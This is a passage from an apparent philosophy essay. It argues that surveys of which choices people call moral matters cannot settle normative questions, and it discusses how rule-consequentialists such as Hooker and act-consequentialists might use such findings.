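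A better survey could ask people whether choosing the wine is a moral matter, then change the facts and ask whether the choice would be wrong if the bottle were stolen or the vineyard cheated its pickers. Anyone who answered "no" and then "yes" would be using "not a moral matter" to mean that nothing was wrong with the purchase as first described. If most people answered that way, the fact that they call some choices non-moral would not count against Scheffler's view.

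### Why surveys don't settle the question

Even a perfect survey of which actions people consider moral matters would show only what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article distinguishes whether a judgement is a moral one (as opposed to, say, a legal or aesthetic one) from whether it is true, and notes that some researchers mistakenly move from the first question to the second. If every respondent said that serving the eldest guest first is a moral matter, it wouldn't follow that serving someone else first is wrong. Respondents might also all say that buying a certain chocolate bar is not a moral matter because they don't know how the cocoa was picked.

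How much the findings matter therefore depends on how a theory uses ordinary opinion. Hooker recommends rule-consequentialism partly because it fits the moral beliefs people hold on reflection, so he has reason to care what those beliefs are, although a quick answer on a phone involves little reflection. Deontologists who defend free evenings by claiming that nearly everyone thinks people may spend them as they like also can't ignore the students who thought it wrong not to help. An act-consequentialist can say that people are mistaken about how much morality covers, but one who relies on the common reaction to Singer's pond has to explain why people are right about the pond and wrong about their evenings.

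Rule-consequentialists can also use the findings as evidence of how hard different rules would be to teach. Four-year-olds already grasp that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, so a rule against it is easy to teach. A rule that made every purchase a matter for guilt would have to overcome the early and apparently well-entrenched belief that some choices are one's own, and that difficulty is a reason to leave it out of the best code.
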